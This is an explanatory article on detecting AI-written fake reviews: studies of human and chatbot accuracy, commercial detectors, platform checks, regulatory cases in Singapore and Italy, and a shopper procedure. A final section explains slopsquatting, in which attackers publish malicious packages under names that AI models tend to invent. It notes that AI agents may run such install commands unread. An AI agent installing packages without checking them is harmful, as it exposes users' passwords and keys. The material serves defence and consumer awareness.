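The name on the employee's papers may belong to an identity theft victim. In the case Otto describes, prosecutors say the group filed false employment records with US agencies in the names of more than 25 victims. An employer that blacklists such a name may later reject the real person. The delivery address, bank details and device identifiers from the fraud are better records to keep for future checks, and a match is a reason to investigate.

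## Judging a review from its text

A shopper usually has only a few sentences, a star rating and a user name to go on, so many people try to judge from the wording whether a reviewer is a real customer. In experiments, they do little better than chance. Some software is much better at recognising AI-written text, but that doesn't establish whether a review is genuine, since honest customers can use AI to write reviews and people can write fake ones without it.

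### How well people do

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), Meng, Harvey and colleagues ran three studies with the same 50 reviews. They picked 25 at random from 1,000 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, which they treated as human-written. OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 generated the other 25 from real product information, with instructions to imitate the style of genuine reviews. The two sets did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, number of mistakes or any other feature they compared, although samples of 25 would reveal only large differences.

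In the first study, 288 adults in the UK read all 50 reviews one at a time, next to the product information, and labelled each as real or AI-generated. They were right 50.8% of the time, recognising 65.8% of the real reviews but only 35.8% of the AI-generated ones.

These readers suspected 35.8% of the fake reviews and 34.2% of the genuine ones, so their suspicions were almost useless for detecting fakes. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 British government study which found that at least one in ten product reviews on shopping platforms is probably fake. If exactly one in ten is fake and AI wrote all the fakes, a review that a reader finds suspicious has a 10.4% chance of being fake, compared with 9.8% for one that seems fine.

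The readers rated their confidence at 67 on average, well above their accuracy. Those who were more confident, or who knew AI tools well, were no more accurate than the others.

Paying people for accuracy doesn't seem to help much either. In an earlier experiment, described in *The Turing test of online reviews*, Kovács (2024) mixed restaurant reviews from 2019 with GPT-4 imitations. He offered a bonus to anyone who classified at least 16 of 20 correctly, and six of 151 people earned it, according to the Association of American Universities' *AI Can Write a More Believable Restaurant Review Than a Human Can* (2024). If everyone had guessed at random, about one person would have earned it, so a few readers may have had some skill.

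Fröhnel, Santelmann and Zarnekow (2025), in *Genuine or Fake?*, found much the same with 151 consumers, who got 53.2% of 906 judgements right. Guessing would usually get between 47% and 53% right. The consumers were especially poor at recognising fake negative reviews.

Practice using AI for writing may help people recognise longer AI-generated texts. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) summarises earlier research in which training raised people's accuracy only to about 55%, but people who used AI for writing every day were very good at recognising AI-generated non-fiction. An article gives them far more text to judge than an Amazon review, which averaged 30 words in Meng and colleagues' sample of 1,000.

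Shoppers may do worse than people in experiments, who know they are looking for fakes. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes one in which people judged whether their chat partner was an AI. Those who knew beforehand that it might be were right 85% of the time, and the others 52%.

### Asking a chatbot

In their second study, Meng and colleagues gave the same 50 reviews to seven leading language models of early 2025, three times each. The models were right between 36% and 50% of the time. Most of those near 50% got there by calling almost everything real, because half the reviews were real. Grok-3 labelled all 50 as real. ChatGPT o1 had written the fakes, but it labelled them fake in only one of 75 attempts. On average, the models caught 9% of the fakes, compared with 36% for the human readers.

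The models' confidence ratings were also high, averaging 86. Newer models may do better, but a shopper who pastes a review into a chatbot can't tell whether a confident answer is more likely to be correct.

### Why negative fakes get through

The third study looked at which reviews people and models got wrong. People tended to suspect reviews with high star ratings. As ratings rose, more people recognised AI-generated reviews as fake (a correlation of 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match), but fewer recognised real reviews as real (−0.72). This suspicion helped them catch fake praise, but it also made them more likely to doubt real praise and believe fake complaints.

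The models relied more on length and tended to accept longer reviews as real, which made them more accurate on long real reviews and less accurate on long fakes. These correlations are rough because they come from only 25 reviews of each kind, but the results for negative reviews match what Fröhnel and colleagues found.

Businesses may already be using AI to write fake negative reviews of their competitors. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) analysed more than 13 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024, comparing those that Trustpilot had linked to a confirmed transaction or experience with those it had not. In the week after OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices, the unverified reviews became more negative relative to the verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. The effect was modest and came mainly from new models rather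 than price cuts.

Lerman and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that companies use AI to attack their rivals. They add that Trustpilot may be better at removing fake positive reviews than fake negative ones. Unhappy customers can also use a new model to write up real complaints, and star ratings alone can't distinguish these customers from saboteurs.

### How a detector can score 99.98% and still fail

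A detector is software trained on examples of human and AI text to tell them apart. Researchers often sum up its performance in a single figure, the F1 score, which combines positive predictive value (the share of flags that are right) with sensitivity (the share of AI texts that it flags):

F1 = 2 × positive predictive value × sensitivity ÷ (positive predictive value + sensitivity)

If a detector flags 90% of AI reviews but only half of its flags are right, its F1 is 64%. This is lower than the average of the two figures, 70%, because F1 gives more weight to the lower one. F1 also depends on the base rate. The earlier example check, which flags 90% of fakes and 5% of genuine cases, has an F1 of 92% if half of the texts are fake and 77% if one in ten is.

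In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026) had six language models generate 78,724 business reviews from short summaries of real Google reviews. For comparison, they used human-written Google reviews from before 2018. They trained RoBERTa, an openly available language model, to tell the two apart, using 70% of the collection. It scored 99.98% on the 15% kept for the final test.

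They then tested the same detector on parts of RAID, a public collection of human and AI texts made for testing detectors. According to *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (2026), RAID contains over six million texts from 11 models, covering eight kinds of writing.

| Test texts | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Google reviews from the same collection | 99.98% |
| RAID film reviews | 40.58% |
| RAID news | 35.55% |
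| RAID Reddit posts | 30.39% |

These scores average the F1 for AI texts with the F1 for human texts. Most of the RAID texts are AI-generated, so a program that labelled everything as AI would have scored just under 50%. The detector did worse than that. (The paper also says that the detector correctly classified only about 50% of the human-written Google reviews. That can't be true if its overall score was 99.98%. In a group that contains only human texts, a single mistake brings this average down to about half.)

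The detector did so well on its own collection because the same six models, following the same 50 prompts, wrote the AI reviews used for both training and testing. On average, the AI reviews had about 21 more punctuation marks and eight more distinct adjectives than the human ones. A detector can get a nearly perfect score by recognizing patterns like these, but they may be missing from a Reddit post or from a review written to different instructions.

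*Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) tests separately how detectors perform on new prompts, new models and new kinds of text. Schäfer and colleagues also tried their detector on reviews that three new models wrote from the same prompts, and it still scored between 99.4% and 100%, even on reviews of 20 to 100 words. Changing only the model therefore made little difference, but the test doesn't show how well the detector would work on new prompts.

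Other studies have found different effects when detectors face a new model. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions generally worked well on answers by five other models. One of these detectors did little better than chance on a different collection of questions and answers, whichever model had written the text. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), though, one detector failed on text by GPT-5.2 and another missed many texts by Gemini. A review site choosing a detector should test it on the site's own reviews, using recent models and prompts that the detector's seller has not seen.

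### Commercial detectors do better

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an older version of RoBERTa trained on text from GPT-2, a 2019 model. The test included 200 Amazon reviews from before 2020 and 200 imitations by each of four recent models. The ranges in the table cover the four models.

| Detector | Human Amazon reviews flagged | AI reviews missed | Human reviews flagged, under 50 words | AI reviews missed, under 50 words |
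|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5% | 0–0.5% | 1.9% | 0–1.5% |
| Originality.ai | 1.7% | 0–1.6% | Refused some texts | Refused some texts |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 0.5–5% | 3.0% | 1.5–13.4% |
| RoBERTa | 31% | 26–51% | 29% | 13–42% |

The title of Meng and colleagues' paper is too broad in calling fake reviews indistinguishable to machines. They tested general chatbots, and commercial software built for detection can be far better. But nobody has published results for that software on their 25 fakes, which imitated real reviewers' mistakes more deliberately.

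The figures in the table are also close to a best case. Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold, the score above which it flags a text, to suit the same texts they tested it on. A review site has to choose its threshold without knowing which reviews are AI-written. There were only about 160 short texts across all genres, so one or two mistakes can noticeably change a percentage.

They also put the AI texts through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites AI text to evade detectors. GPTZero then missed about half or more in most categories, and Originality.ai missed up to 21% of the shorter texts. Pangram still caught nearly all the AI texts.

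Results for newer models are similar. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors on text by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The detectors missed at most 1% of the AI passages when the models followed a simple prompt, but between 10% and 18% when the models imitated a particular author. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages as AI, while Originality.ai flagged 4%. The passages were about 500 words long and included no reviews, so the error rates on a two-sentence review could be quite different.

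Pangram costs about a sixth of a cent per short text, so price is unlikely to stop a large site from using a detector. A shopper would have to paste in reviews one by one, and would still learn only whether AI had written them.

### Testing the usual reading tips

Shopping guides often warn against reviews that are too enthusiastic, repeat the product's name or lack detail. Some list spelling mistakes as a sign that a person wrote the review.

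**Too much enthusiasm** is a weak sign that a review is fake, because many real customers are enthusiastic. In Meng and colleagues' sample, the real reviews averaged 4.4 stars and the AI-generated ones 3.9, so a reader who distrusted praise would have suspected real reviews slightly more often than fake ones. Distrusting praise also doesn't help a reader spot fake complaints.

**Repeated product names.** The evidence for this sign is indirect, and Meng and colleagues didn't measure it. Schäfer and colleagues mention a study of over 6,000 reviews in which AI-generated ones tended to mimic the product description. But the researcher had labelled the Amazon reviews as AI or human by hand. If he treated sales language as a sign of AI when labelling, he would inevitably find it in the AI group. Honest customers can also copy a long product name from the page, and a faker can easily leave it out.

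**A review with little detail may still be genuine.** Half of the 1,000 real reviews that Meng and colleagues examined had fewer than two sentences. In the smaller set that people judged, the AI-generated reviews averaged 66 words, compared with 36 for the real ones. Lerman and colleagues cite research that found AI reviews less specific and less emotional than human ones, but they doubt that this difference will last as models improve.

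**Spelling mistakes.** People in Kovács' pilot study often recognised human reviews by their typos and capital letters, so he had GPT-4 include some in the main experiments. The Reuters Institute reports that some honest writers now add typos on purpose so that nobody mistakes their work for AI, and a Singapore operation added them to make fake reviews more convincing.

To see why detail no longer settles the matter, compare two invented reviews of an electric kettle:

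> **A.** Got this for my mum's flat after her old one packed up in March. Two cups take about a minute and a half. The lid sticks a bit when it's hot, and the lead only just reaches the socket behind her bread bin.

> **B.** Good kettle, boils fast. Bit loud but does the job

The text of reviews A and B can't show which is genuine. Review A sounds more like the work of someone who has used the kettle, but with AI it takes a faker no more effort than review B. A language model could estimate the boiling time from the wattage, take the length of the lead from the product page, find the sticking lid in other people's reviews and invent the mother and her bread bin. Review B could come from a customer who has used the kettle every day for a year and has little to say about it. It is just as possible that A is genuine and B is fake.

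Details in a review are still useful to a shopper who can check them. If a reviewer praises a kettle's temperature control and the product page says it has none, the claim is false, although a real customer may have reviewed the wrong model. Anyone can also measure a cable or look for the same complaint elsewhere. A true detail doesn't show that the reviewer owns the kettle, but it helps the shopper decide whether to buy it.

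Text left over from a chatbot is stronger evidence of AI use than a general impression of the style. Dibia examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestselling books and found that some reviewers used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about shallow writing, while others gave specific evidence, such as pages of chatbot replies or an author who did not seem to exist. A shopper who finds "Here is a friendlier version of your review" at the top of a review can be fairly sure that AI helped to write it, but the reviewer may still have bought the product.

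### What a perfect AI detector would get wrong

Even a perfect detector of AI text would flag genuine reviews that customers wrote with AI and miss fake ones that people wrote without it.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 reviews are fake, and AI wrote 60 of the fakes while people wrote the other 40. Suppose also that one in five of the 900 genuine customers used AI.

| | AI-written, so flagged | Human-written, so not flagged |
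|---|---|---|
| **Fake** | 60 | 40 |
| **Genuine** | 180 | 720 |

The perfect detector flags 240 reviews, and only 60 of them, or 25%, are fake. It misses all 40 human-written fakes. A site that deleted everything the detector flagged would remove three genuine reviews for every fake. That ratio gets worse as more genuine customers use AI to write their reviews, even if the number of fakes stays the same.

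The detector also has to distinguish text that AI helped edit from text that AI wrote. In an example from Pangram, its detector rated a human-written paragraph "lightly edited" after ChatGPT was asked to clean it up, and "moderately edited" after ChatGPT was asked for more vibrant language. According to The Decoder, the free version doesn't show these grades and labels moderately assisted text simply as "AI-generated". A customer who describes a real hotel stay and asks a chatbot to make the description livelier could therefore get the same label as someone who has never been there.

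Watermarks, hidden patterns that a model builds into its text, would have the same problem, since they also show only that AI wrote something. Meng and colleagues add that current watermarks don't work on texts as short as reviews.

A detector is more useful to a site like Yelp, which bans AI-written reviews even if they are honest. A site that accepts AI help can use a detector to choose which reviews to investigate, but it needs other evidence before it removes one. Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites can't avoid mass-produced fakes without a trustworthy way to verify purchases.

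## Checking the purchase, the account and the pattern behind reviews

A review platform has records that readers never see. These may show whether the reviewer's account bought the product, how old the account is, which phone or computer posted the review, and what else the account has reviewed. A language model can rewrite a review in seconds but can't change these records. Fakers get round checks on them by paying real people who have normal accounts, phones and purchases.

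### What a recorded purchase proves

A "verified purchase" label means the platform has a record of the reviewer's account buying the product. This makes each fake review with the label more expensive, because someone has to buy the product first. The label doesn't show who paid, whether anyone used the product, or who wrote the review.

Singapore's competition and consumer regulator, CCCS (2025), investigated the car-care business Lambency Detailing, which had posted five-star reviews of itself on the site Sgcarmart for two years. The business wrote them with ChatGPT and submitted them under its customers' names, using a QR code that required no account. One customer found a review she hadn't written and complained. The customers and their cars were real, so checking the names against sales records would not have exposed the fake reviews. Sgcarmart has considered asking reviewers to confirm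 by text message or email, which would help if the site uses contact details that the business didn't supply.

Sellers can also get verified-purchase reviews by refunding the buyers. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes how sellers offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews, often through Facebook. The reviewer orders the product at full price and posts the review, and the seller then repays them outside the platform, so the platform's records show only an ordinary sale.

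Repaying a recruit who buys and reviews a product costs the seller less than the product's price. Suppose a kettle sells for £40, costs £12 to make and deliver, and the marketplace keeps £6 of each sale. The seller receives £34, repays the recruit £40 and spends £12 on the kettle, so the review costs £18.

For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), the marketing researchers Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio watched Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers, and followed about 1,500 of the sellers' products on Amazon. Ratings and review numbers rose while sellers were buying reviews. After the sellers stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, especially for new products. The researchers concluded that most of the sellers were promoting poor products rather than helping good ones get noticed. A shopper can look for the same pattern of early praise followed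 by complaints.

A missing "verified purchase" label is weak evidence that a review is fake. Someone who received the product as a gift or bought it elsewhere has no purchase on record with the site hosting the review. A site that accepts reviews only from recorded buyers also excludes these people.

### Accounts, devices and sudden bursts

Platforms also look for accounts that don't behave like separate customers. According to Trustpilot's description in AGCM (2026), a decision by the Italian competition authority, its software screens every review before and after publication and checks for businesses whose review invitations get an unusually high response rate. Most customers ignore such invitations, so a business that gets responses from nearly everyone may be inviting accounts it controls.

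When someone challenges a review, Trustpilot's staff may examine the account and then ask the reviewer for proof, such as an invoice, a delivery note or phone records. A genuine customer may have thrown these away, or may not want to send phone records to a review site.

Shared internet addresses can be just as hard to interpret. In one case in the Italian file, Trustpilot had removed a group of reviews, apparently because they all came from a single address. The business said it asked customers for a review at the end of a call or when they signed a contract. Reviews that customers wrote over the Wi-Fi in one of its shops would share an address, but so would reviews that were all written by one employee. Asking a few of the customers might show which happened.

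A sudden burst of reviews is another warning sign. In 2023 the Italian company Reparadora received 26 reviews on Trustpilot, six of them negative. Between March and the end of May 2024 it received 247, about 38 times the earlier monthly rate, and 235 were negative. Some arrived minutes apart. Reparadora gave Trustpilot evidence from private investigators that many came from a competitor and asked it to remove them, but Trustpilot did not. A court in Rome later ordered Trustpilot to hide hundreds of the reviews.

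Extortionists also post reviews in bursts. Mothership (2026) reports that a Singapore restaurant received a flood of bad reviews in November 2025, along with a demand for a fee to stop them. Google's help page warns businesses about the same pattern, a sudden increase in one-star and two-star reviews followed by a request for money to remove them.

But honest customers also complain in bursts. An airline that cancels a day's flights may get hundreds of genuine complaints by the evening. A platform that removed them for arriving together would hide the problem when travellers most need to know about it. And a patient faker can avoid a burst by posting a few reviews a week.

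### How network detection works

Posting slowly doesn't hide which accounts wrote the reviews. A limited number of people will post fake reviews for money, so the same people tend to work for many sellers. Network detection looks for this overlap. The table is an invented example that lists six of the accounts that reviewed five products.

| Account | Products reviewed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Kettle, lamp, dog bed |
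| 2 | Kettle, lamp, dog bed |
| 3 | Kettle, lamp, dog bed |
| 4 | Kettle, novel |
| 5 | Novel, tent |
| 6 | Lamp, tent |

1. Count the reviewers that each pair of products shares. The kettle, the lamp and the dog bed share three with one another. The other linked pairs, such as the novel and the tent, share one.
2. Work out how much overlap to expect by chance. Suppose each product has 50 reviewers, on a site where 100,000 reviewers choose products at random. Two products would share 50 × 50 ÷ 100,000 = 0.025 reviewers on average, and the chance of sharing three or more is about 1 in 400,000.
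3. Allow for the size of the site. With 10,000 products there are about 50 million pairs, so roughly 130 pairs would share three reviewers by luck. One such pair therefore proves little. Luck would almost never produce three products that all share the same three reviewers, even on a site this large.
4. Allow for shared interests. Real customers don't choose at random. Dog owners review both beds and leads, and people in a small town review the same few restaurants. The platform should compare the overlap with that of similar products. A kettle, a lamp and a dog bed have no obvious audience in common.
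5. Look for other evidence before removing anything. Accounts 1, 2 and 3 are more suspicious if they reviewed the products in the same order, within days of one another, or from the same phone.

*Detecting Fake-Review Buyers Using Network Structure* (He, Hollenbeck, Proserpio and two colleagues, 2022) tested this approach. Earlier researchers had often relied on fakes written in a laboratory, or on guesses about which real reviews were fake. This team knew from the Facebook groups which Amazon sellers were buying reviews. Those sellers' products clustered together because they shared reviewers, and software could identify them accurately from the network even without known examples to learn from. The data predate ChatGPT, but AI has probably weakened this method less than text-based checks, because a person still has to buy the product even if AI writes the review.

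A broker can weaken the pattern by hiring more people and giving each less work, but this costs more. Recruits can also review random products to look normal, which could link an innocent seller to the group. The method is better at finding sellers who buy reviews than at identifying which of their reviews were bought. Account 4 may belong to an honest customer who liked the kettle, and deleting all the kettle's reviews would delete that customer's review too.

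Which?'s *How recovery scammers target recent scam victims on Trustpilot* shows the overlap in practice. After Which? reported suspicious reviews of several firms to Trustpilot, Trustpilot found more fakes and blocked accounts that had left many similar reviews on similar company profiles. Trustpilot described finding this pattern only after Which? had alerted it to the firms.

Each platform also sees only its own part of a network. Amazon's *The Coalition for Trusted Reviews brings industry leaders together* describes a group whose members, including Booking.com, Glassdoor and Expedia, share information about the networks they find.

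### The Singapore operation

On 30 September 2026, Singapore's regulator, now called CCS, announced its largest fake-review investigation so far by number of businesses. According to The Business Times' *45 businesses, fake review provider taken to task over fabricated online reviews* (2026), the company Reputifly ran two websites, BuyReviewSG and GetReviewSG, that provided fake reviews to about 100 businesses. The service began in 2023 or earlier and covered platforms including Google, Facebook, Tripadvisor, Carousell, Yelp and Trustpilot.

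AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) describes how Reputifly used AI to write reviews for its clients, including local details and deliberate flaws to make them more convincing. Reputifly then recruited real people on the messaging app Telegram and paid them to post the reviews. Clients bought packages of reviews that appeared at intervals, and could follow their ratings on a dashboard. If a platform removed reviews, Reputifly replaced them, up to a limit of 30%.

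Because Reputifly replaced removed reviews, a platform could remove many fakes without the client noticing much. Suppose a client ordered 50 reviews and the platform removed one in five. Reputifly would have to submit about 63 to keep 50 on display. The platform could report 13 removals, and the client would still have everything it paid for. Those 13 replacements would fall within the 30% limit if it applied to the size of the order.

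Fake reviews are cheap in Singapore. CNA's *Sold for S$5 per post* (2026) found six businesses that had used two suppliers, including a law firm, a funeral home and a private investigator. Rahman (2026), in *Inside Singapore’s fake review trade*, found listings that offered S$1 to S$2 per review. A new business doesn't need many to raise its score on Trustpilot, which starts each business with the equivalent of seven reviews averaging 3.5 stars. Ignoring the extra weight Trustpilot gives recent reviews, 14 five-star reviews, which would cost S$70 at S$5 each, would raise a new business's score to (7 × 3.5 + 14 × 5) ÷ 21 = 4.5.

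The table compares the checks that a platform or reader might have tried against the Singapore operation.

| Check | Would it have worked? |
|---|---|
| Reading the text | Probably not, given the local details and flaws |
| AI-text detector | Perhaps, but it would also flag honest customers who used AI |
| Account and device history | Mostly not, because real people posted the reviews |
| Looking for bursts | Mostly not, because the reviews appeared at intervals |
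| Requiring a recorded purchase | Yes, against recruits who bought nothing, unless clients began refunding purchases |
| Network detection | Yes, if the same recruits worked for several clients |
| Examining the supplier's records | Yes, but this usually takes an investigator with legal powers |

A purchase requirement is hard to apply to many of these businesses because Google has no record of who ate at a restaurant or hired a lawyer. Network detection also needs care, because an enthusiastic resident may honestly review dozens of places in their city. Network detection would have been most useful where the same accounts praised businesses that few people need, or that few need more than once.

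The first phase of the investigation covered Reputifly and 47 of its clients. Reputifly admitted its part and promised to stop, to publish an apology for six months and to donate its proceeds from the service to charity. Forty-five of the clients admitted buying reviews and agreed to stop, remove the fakes and apologise for six months on their websites, on social media and at their premises. The other two would not agree to the regulator's terms, and it is still investigating them. A second phase covers the remaining clients and other businesses that may have bought reviews.

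### What 7.8 million removals measure

Trustpilot (2026) announced in November that it had removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025. NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) reports that the company removed 4.5 million the year before. It also reports that 70 million reviews were submitted in 2025, so Trustpilot removed 11% of them. Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) reports that automated systems made 91% of the removals, which leaves about 700,000 made by other methods.

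Trustpilot calls everything it removed fake, but the total doesn't show how many of the removed reviews were genuine or how many fakes stayed up. Two invented cases would both produce it:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes submitted | 8.0 million | 15.0 million |
| Fakes removed | 7.5 million | 6.5 million |
| Genuine reviews removed | 0.3 million | 1.3 million |
| **Total removed** | **7.8 million** | **7.8 million** |
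| Fakes still on the site | 0.5 million | 8.5 million |
| Share of published reviews that are fake | 0.8% | 13.7% |

About one in every 120 reviews a reader meets would be fake in case A, and one in seven in case B. The rise from 4.5 million removals doesn't help to choose between the cases, since it could mean more fakes, better detection, more mistakes, or suppliers replacing what the company removes. The 91% doesn't help either, because it measures how much of the work software does, not how often the software is right.

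The Italian decision cites nine documents with complaints that Trustpilot removed genuine reviews and 22 with complaints that it left fakes up. These are complaints, not findings, and businesses may be keener to report fake criticism than customers are to report a lost review. Measuring the errors would take an audit. Researchers could post known fakes and count how many stay up, then ask the writers of a random sample of removed reviews for proof of their experience.

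Which? ran a small version of the first test on Google. It added a fake business and bought reviews for it from a broker. The reviews appeared, even though Google says it scans every review before publishing it. This proves that fake reviews can get through, but a test of one business can't show how often they do.

Counting the reviews that disappear from a site has similar limits. *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a study of 2.7 million Google Maps reviews. The 1.95% can't be compared with Trustpilot's 11% because it leaves out reviews that Google blocked before publication or removed after the first week. It may also include reviews that their writers deleted.

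### Italy's case against Trustpilot

The Italian Competition Authority fined Trustpilot €4 million in March 2026, about 2% of the group's 2024 revenue. According to the authority's *Trustpilot to pay a €4 million fine for unfair commercial practice* (2026), the company did not adequately check whether reviews were authentic, including some it labelled as verified. The authority also found that businesses could choose which customers to invite to leave reviews, and that consumers could not easily find out how the platform and its paid services worked.

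A "Verified" label on Trustpilot doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewer bought anything. A review can get the label because the reviewer sent in proof, or because the business used an automatic invitation. According to AGCM, even a welcome email from the business can trigger an automatic invitation. Trustpilot argued at its hearing that reviews from these invitations deserve the label because the invitations show some contact between the business and the reviewer, and give Trustpilot more information for its checks.

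Businesses can send 50 Trustpilot review invitations a month for free, and more if they pay. Trustpilot's rules forbid inviting only happy customers, but the company accepted at the hearing that nothing technical prevents it. Such selective invitations can distort a score without any fake reviews. Suppose a business has 800 happy customers, who give five stars, and 200 unhappy ones, who give one. Without invitations, eight happy and ten unhappy customers write reviews. If the business invites only the happy ones and 80 more of them respond, its average is 4.6. If it invites everyone and 20 more unhappy customers also respond, the average is 4.0.

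At one business, the authority found that the monthly average rating between May 2024 and April 2025 ranged from 1.4 to 3.7 for unprompted reviews and from 4 to 4.9 for invited ones. This gap is weak evidence of selective invitations. Unhappy customers are probably the most likely to write without an invitation, so a gap would appear even if the business invited everyone. Emails from Trustpilot's Italian sales company are more damaging. In one, the company warned a customer who wanted to cancel a paid plan that unprompted reviews would lower its score.

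The team that checks reviews refused to restore the reviews from a single internet address. The employee who looked into the complaint then told the business to invite the same customers again by hand. Trustpilot replied at the hearing that this advice contradicted how its system works, and that sales staff are not well informed about its checks.

Trustpilot told Reuters that it strongly disagreed with the finding's conclusions and would appeal. Profiles of businesses that pay for a subscription carry a notice of this, which Trustpilot had moved to the top of the profile in January 2026, before the fine.

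### What the law requires, and how regulators enforce it

The Italian authority could act against the platform itself because of a rule from a 2019 EU directive. AGCM's draft guidelines, *Schema Linee guida recensioni online*, explain that Italian law treats it as misleading to present reviews as coming from real customers without taking reasonable steps to check that they do.

Since April 2025, Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has placed a similar duty on any business that publishes reviews, not only specialist sites. The CMA can decide cases without going to court and fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) lists five investigations into misleading reviews, involving Autotrader, Feefo, Dignity, Just Eat and Pasta Evangelists. All five were still open in October 2026, so the CMA had not decided whether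 any of these companies broke the law. Cochrane also warns that a business may be commissioning fake reviews if it asks its own staff to write them.

The American rule mainly targets businesses that buy, sell or write fake reviews. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) lists six banned practices and puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation. If a court counted each review separately, 50 fakes could cost a business about $2.65 million. That is a strong deterrent only if businesses expect the FTC to find them and take them to court. The ten companies that received warning letters in December 2025 did not have to pay anything.

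Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a business interest in leaving fake reviews up. Osborne notes that the Bureau has made no finding. The same question applies to any platform that earns money from the sellers or businesses it is supposed to police.

The Italian authority took about ten months to decide its case, much longer than a shopper can usually wait. Regulators can make it riskier for businesses to buy fake reviews, but a shopper can't assume that a business is honest just because no regulator has acted against it.

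### A procedure for shoppers

The first three steps take about five minutes and are usually enough for a cheap product that is easy to return. The others are worth the time for an expensive purchase, or when choosing a builder, clinic or lawyer.

1. Find out what the label means. On Amazon, "verified purchase" refers to an order. On Trustpilot, clicking on "Verified" shows whether the reviewer sent proof or only answered an automatic invitation.
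2. Sort the reviews by date. Look for a burst of praise or criticism, and read what customers wrote afterwards. A burst may have an innocent cause, such as a sale or a breakdown in service, and the reviews often mention it.
3. Read some reviews with two, three or four stars. CCCS recommends looking at the spread of scores as well as the average. Someone who is paying for reviews has little reason to buy a lukewarm one. Complaints about a specific fault are the most useful, because the shopper can check them.
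4. Open the profiles of a few reviewers, if they are public. Several accounts that have all praised the same unrelated businesses are a warning sign. One person with many enthusiastic reviews is not.
5. Look for evidence that the seller doesn't control. Another review site is only a partial check, since the Singapore operation posted on at least six. A laboratory test by a consumer organisation is better for a product, and an official licence register or a recent customer whom the shopper finds independently is better for a service.
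6. Limit the loss if the reviews turn out to be wrong. Check the returns policy before paying, use a payment method that allows a dispute, and don't pay a builder the full price in advance.

A shopper who is offered money or a gift card for a five-star review should keep a picture of the offer and report it to the platform. The picture is much better evidence than a suspicion about somebody's writing. Someone who has already posted an honest review shouldn't change it in return for a refund.

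Many people now ask an AI assistant to summarise reviews instead of reading them. In a survey for Trustpilot, reported by Business Quarter, 88% of UK respondents who use AI for this kind of research would trust a summary based on independent review sites. An assistant run by a company other than the review site normally sees only the published reviews, not the purchase records, devices or shared accounts behind them. If 30 of a product's 50 reviews are fakes that praise its battery, an assistant can accurately report that most reviews praise the battery, even though the battery may be poor.

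The assistant can help a shopper find things to check, but there is little point in asking it which reviews are fake, since chatbots have done badly at that. The shopper can ask which sites it used, how many reviews support each point and when customers wrote them. It can also list the faults that several reviewers describe, with links, and separate the reviews posted before a sudden burst from those posted after it. The shopper should then open a few of the links, because an assistant can misquote a review or mix up two models of the same product. If it can't provide links, the shopper should go to the review page and start with the first step.

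## Checking an unfamiliar package before installing it

A developer asks an AI model how to extract tables from PDF files in Python. The model replies with code and a command to install a package the developer has never heard of. The package's code may start running during installation, with access to any passwords and keys on the machine. An AI agent that writes software may run the command itself, without anyone reading the package's name.

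An AI model that recommends a package may have made up its name. If nobody has published a package under that name, the installation fails. But anyone can claim an unused name, so an attacker can find out which names models tend to invent and publish harmful code under them. This attack is called slopsquatting, after "typosquatting", in which attackers register likely misspellings of real package names.

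### Why models invent names and repeat them

A language model without a search tool writes whatever package name is likely to come next, given the text it learned from, without looking it up. For a package that appears in thousands of programs, the likely name is also the right one. For an unusual task, the model may invent a plausible name from familiar parts. Park's *Slopsquatting*, written for the security company Trend Micro, gives examples such as "wave" joined to "socket". Models also borrow names from other programming languages. Durnas's *What is Slopsquatting* reports that 8.7% of the Python package names that models invented in one large study belonged to real JavaScript packages.

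The same invented package names recur because a model tends to give the same likely answer to the same request. Different companies' models may also invent the same names because they learn from much of the same public text. If many tutorials refer to a package by a nickname, several models may suggest installing a package by that name.

AI models are more likely to get the address of a newer project wrong because newer projects appear less often in their training text, or not at all. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, asked six models for the addresses of projects on GitHub, where an address includes the owner's name. The models got the address wrong 0.9% of the time for famous projects from 2013 to 2018, but 92.4% for popular projects from 2025.

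### How often it happens

*Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference, describes a large study of invented package names. The researchers gave 16 models about 19,000 programming requests each, in Python or JavaScript. They collected package names from any installation commands in the answers, and also asked each model which packages its code needed and which would help with the original request. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the registry's list.

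Commercial models invented 5.2% of the package names, and open models, which anyone can download and run, invented 21.7%. Together they invented 205,474 different names. When the team repeated requests that had produced invented names, about 45% of those names came back every time (the full paper gives 43%).

The overall average was nearly 20%. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) was still using that figure as its headline in August, but it is out of date because most of the package names it was based on came from open models released in 2023 and 2024.

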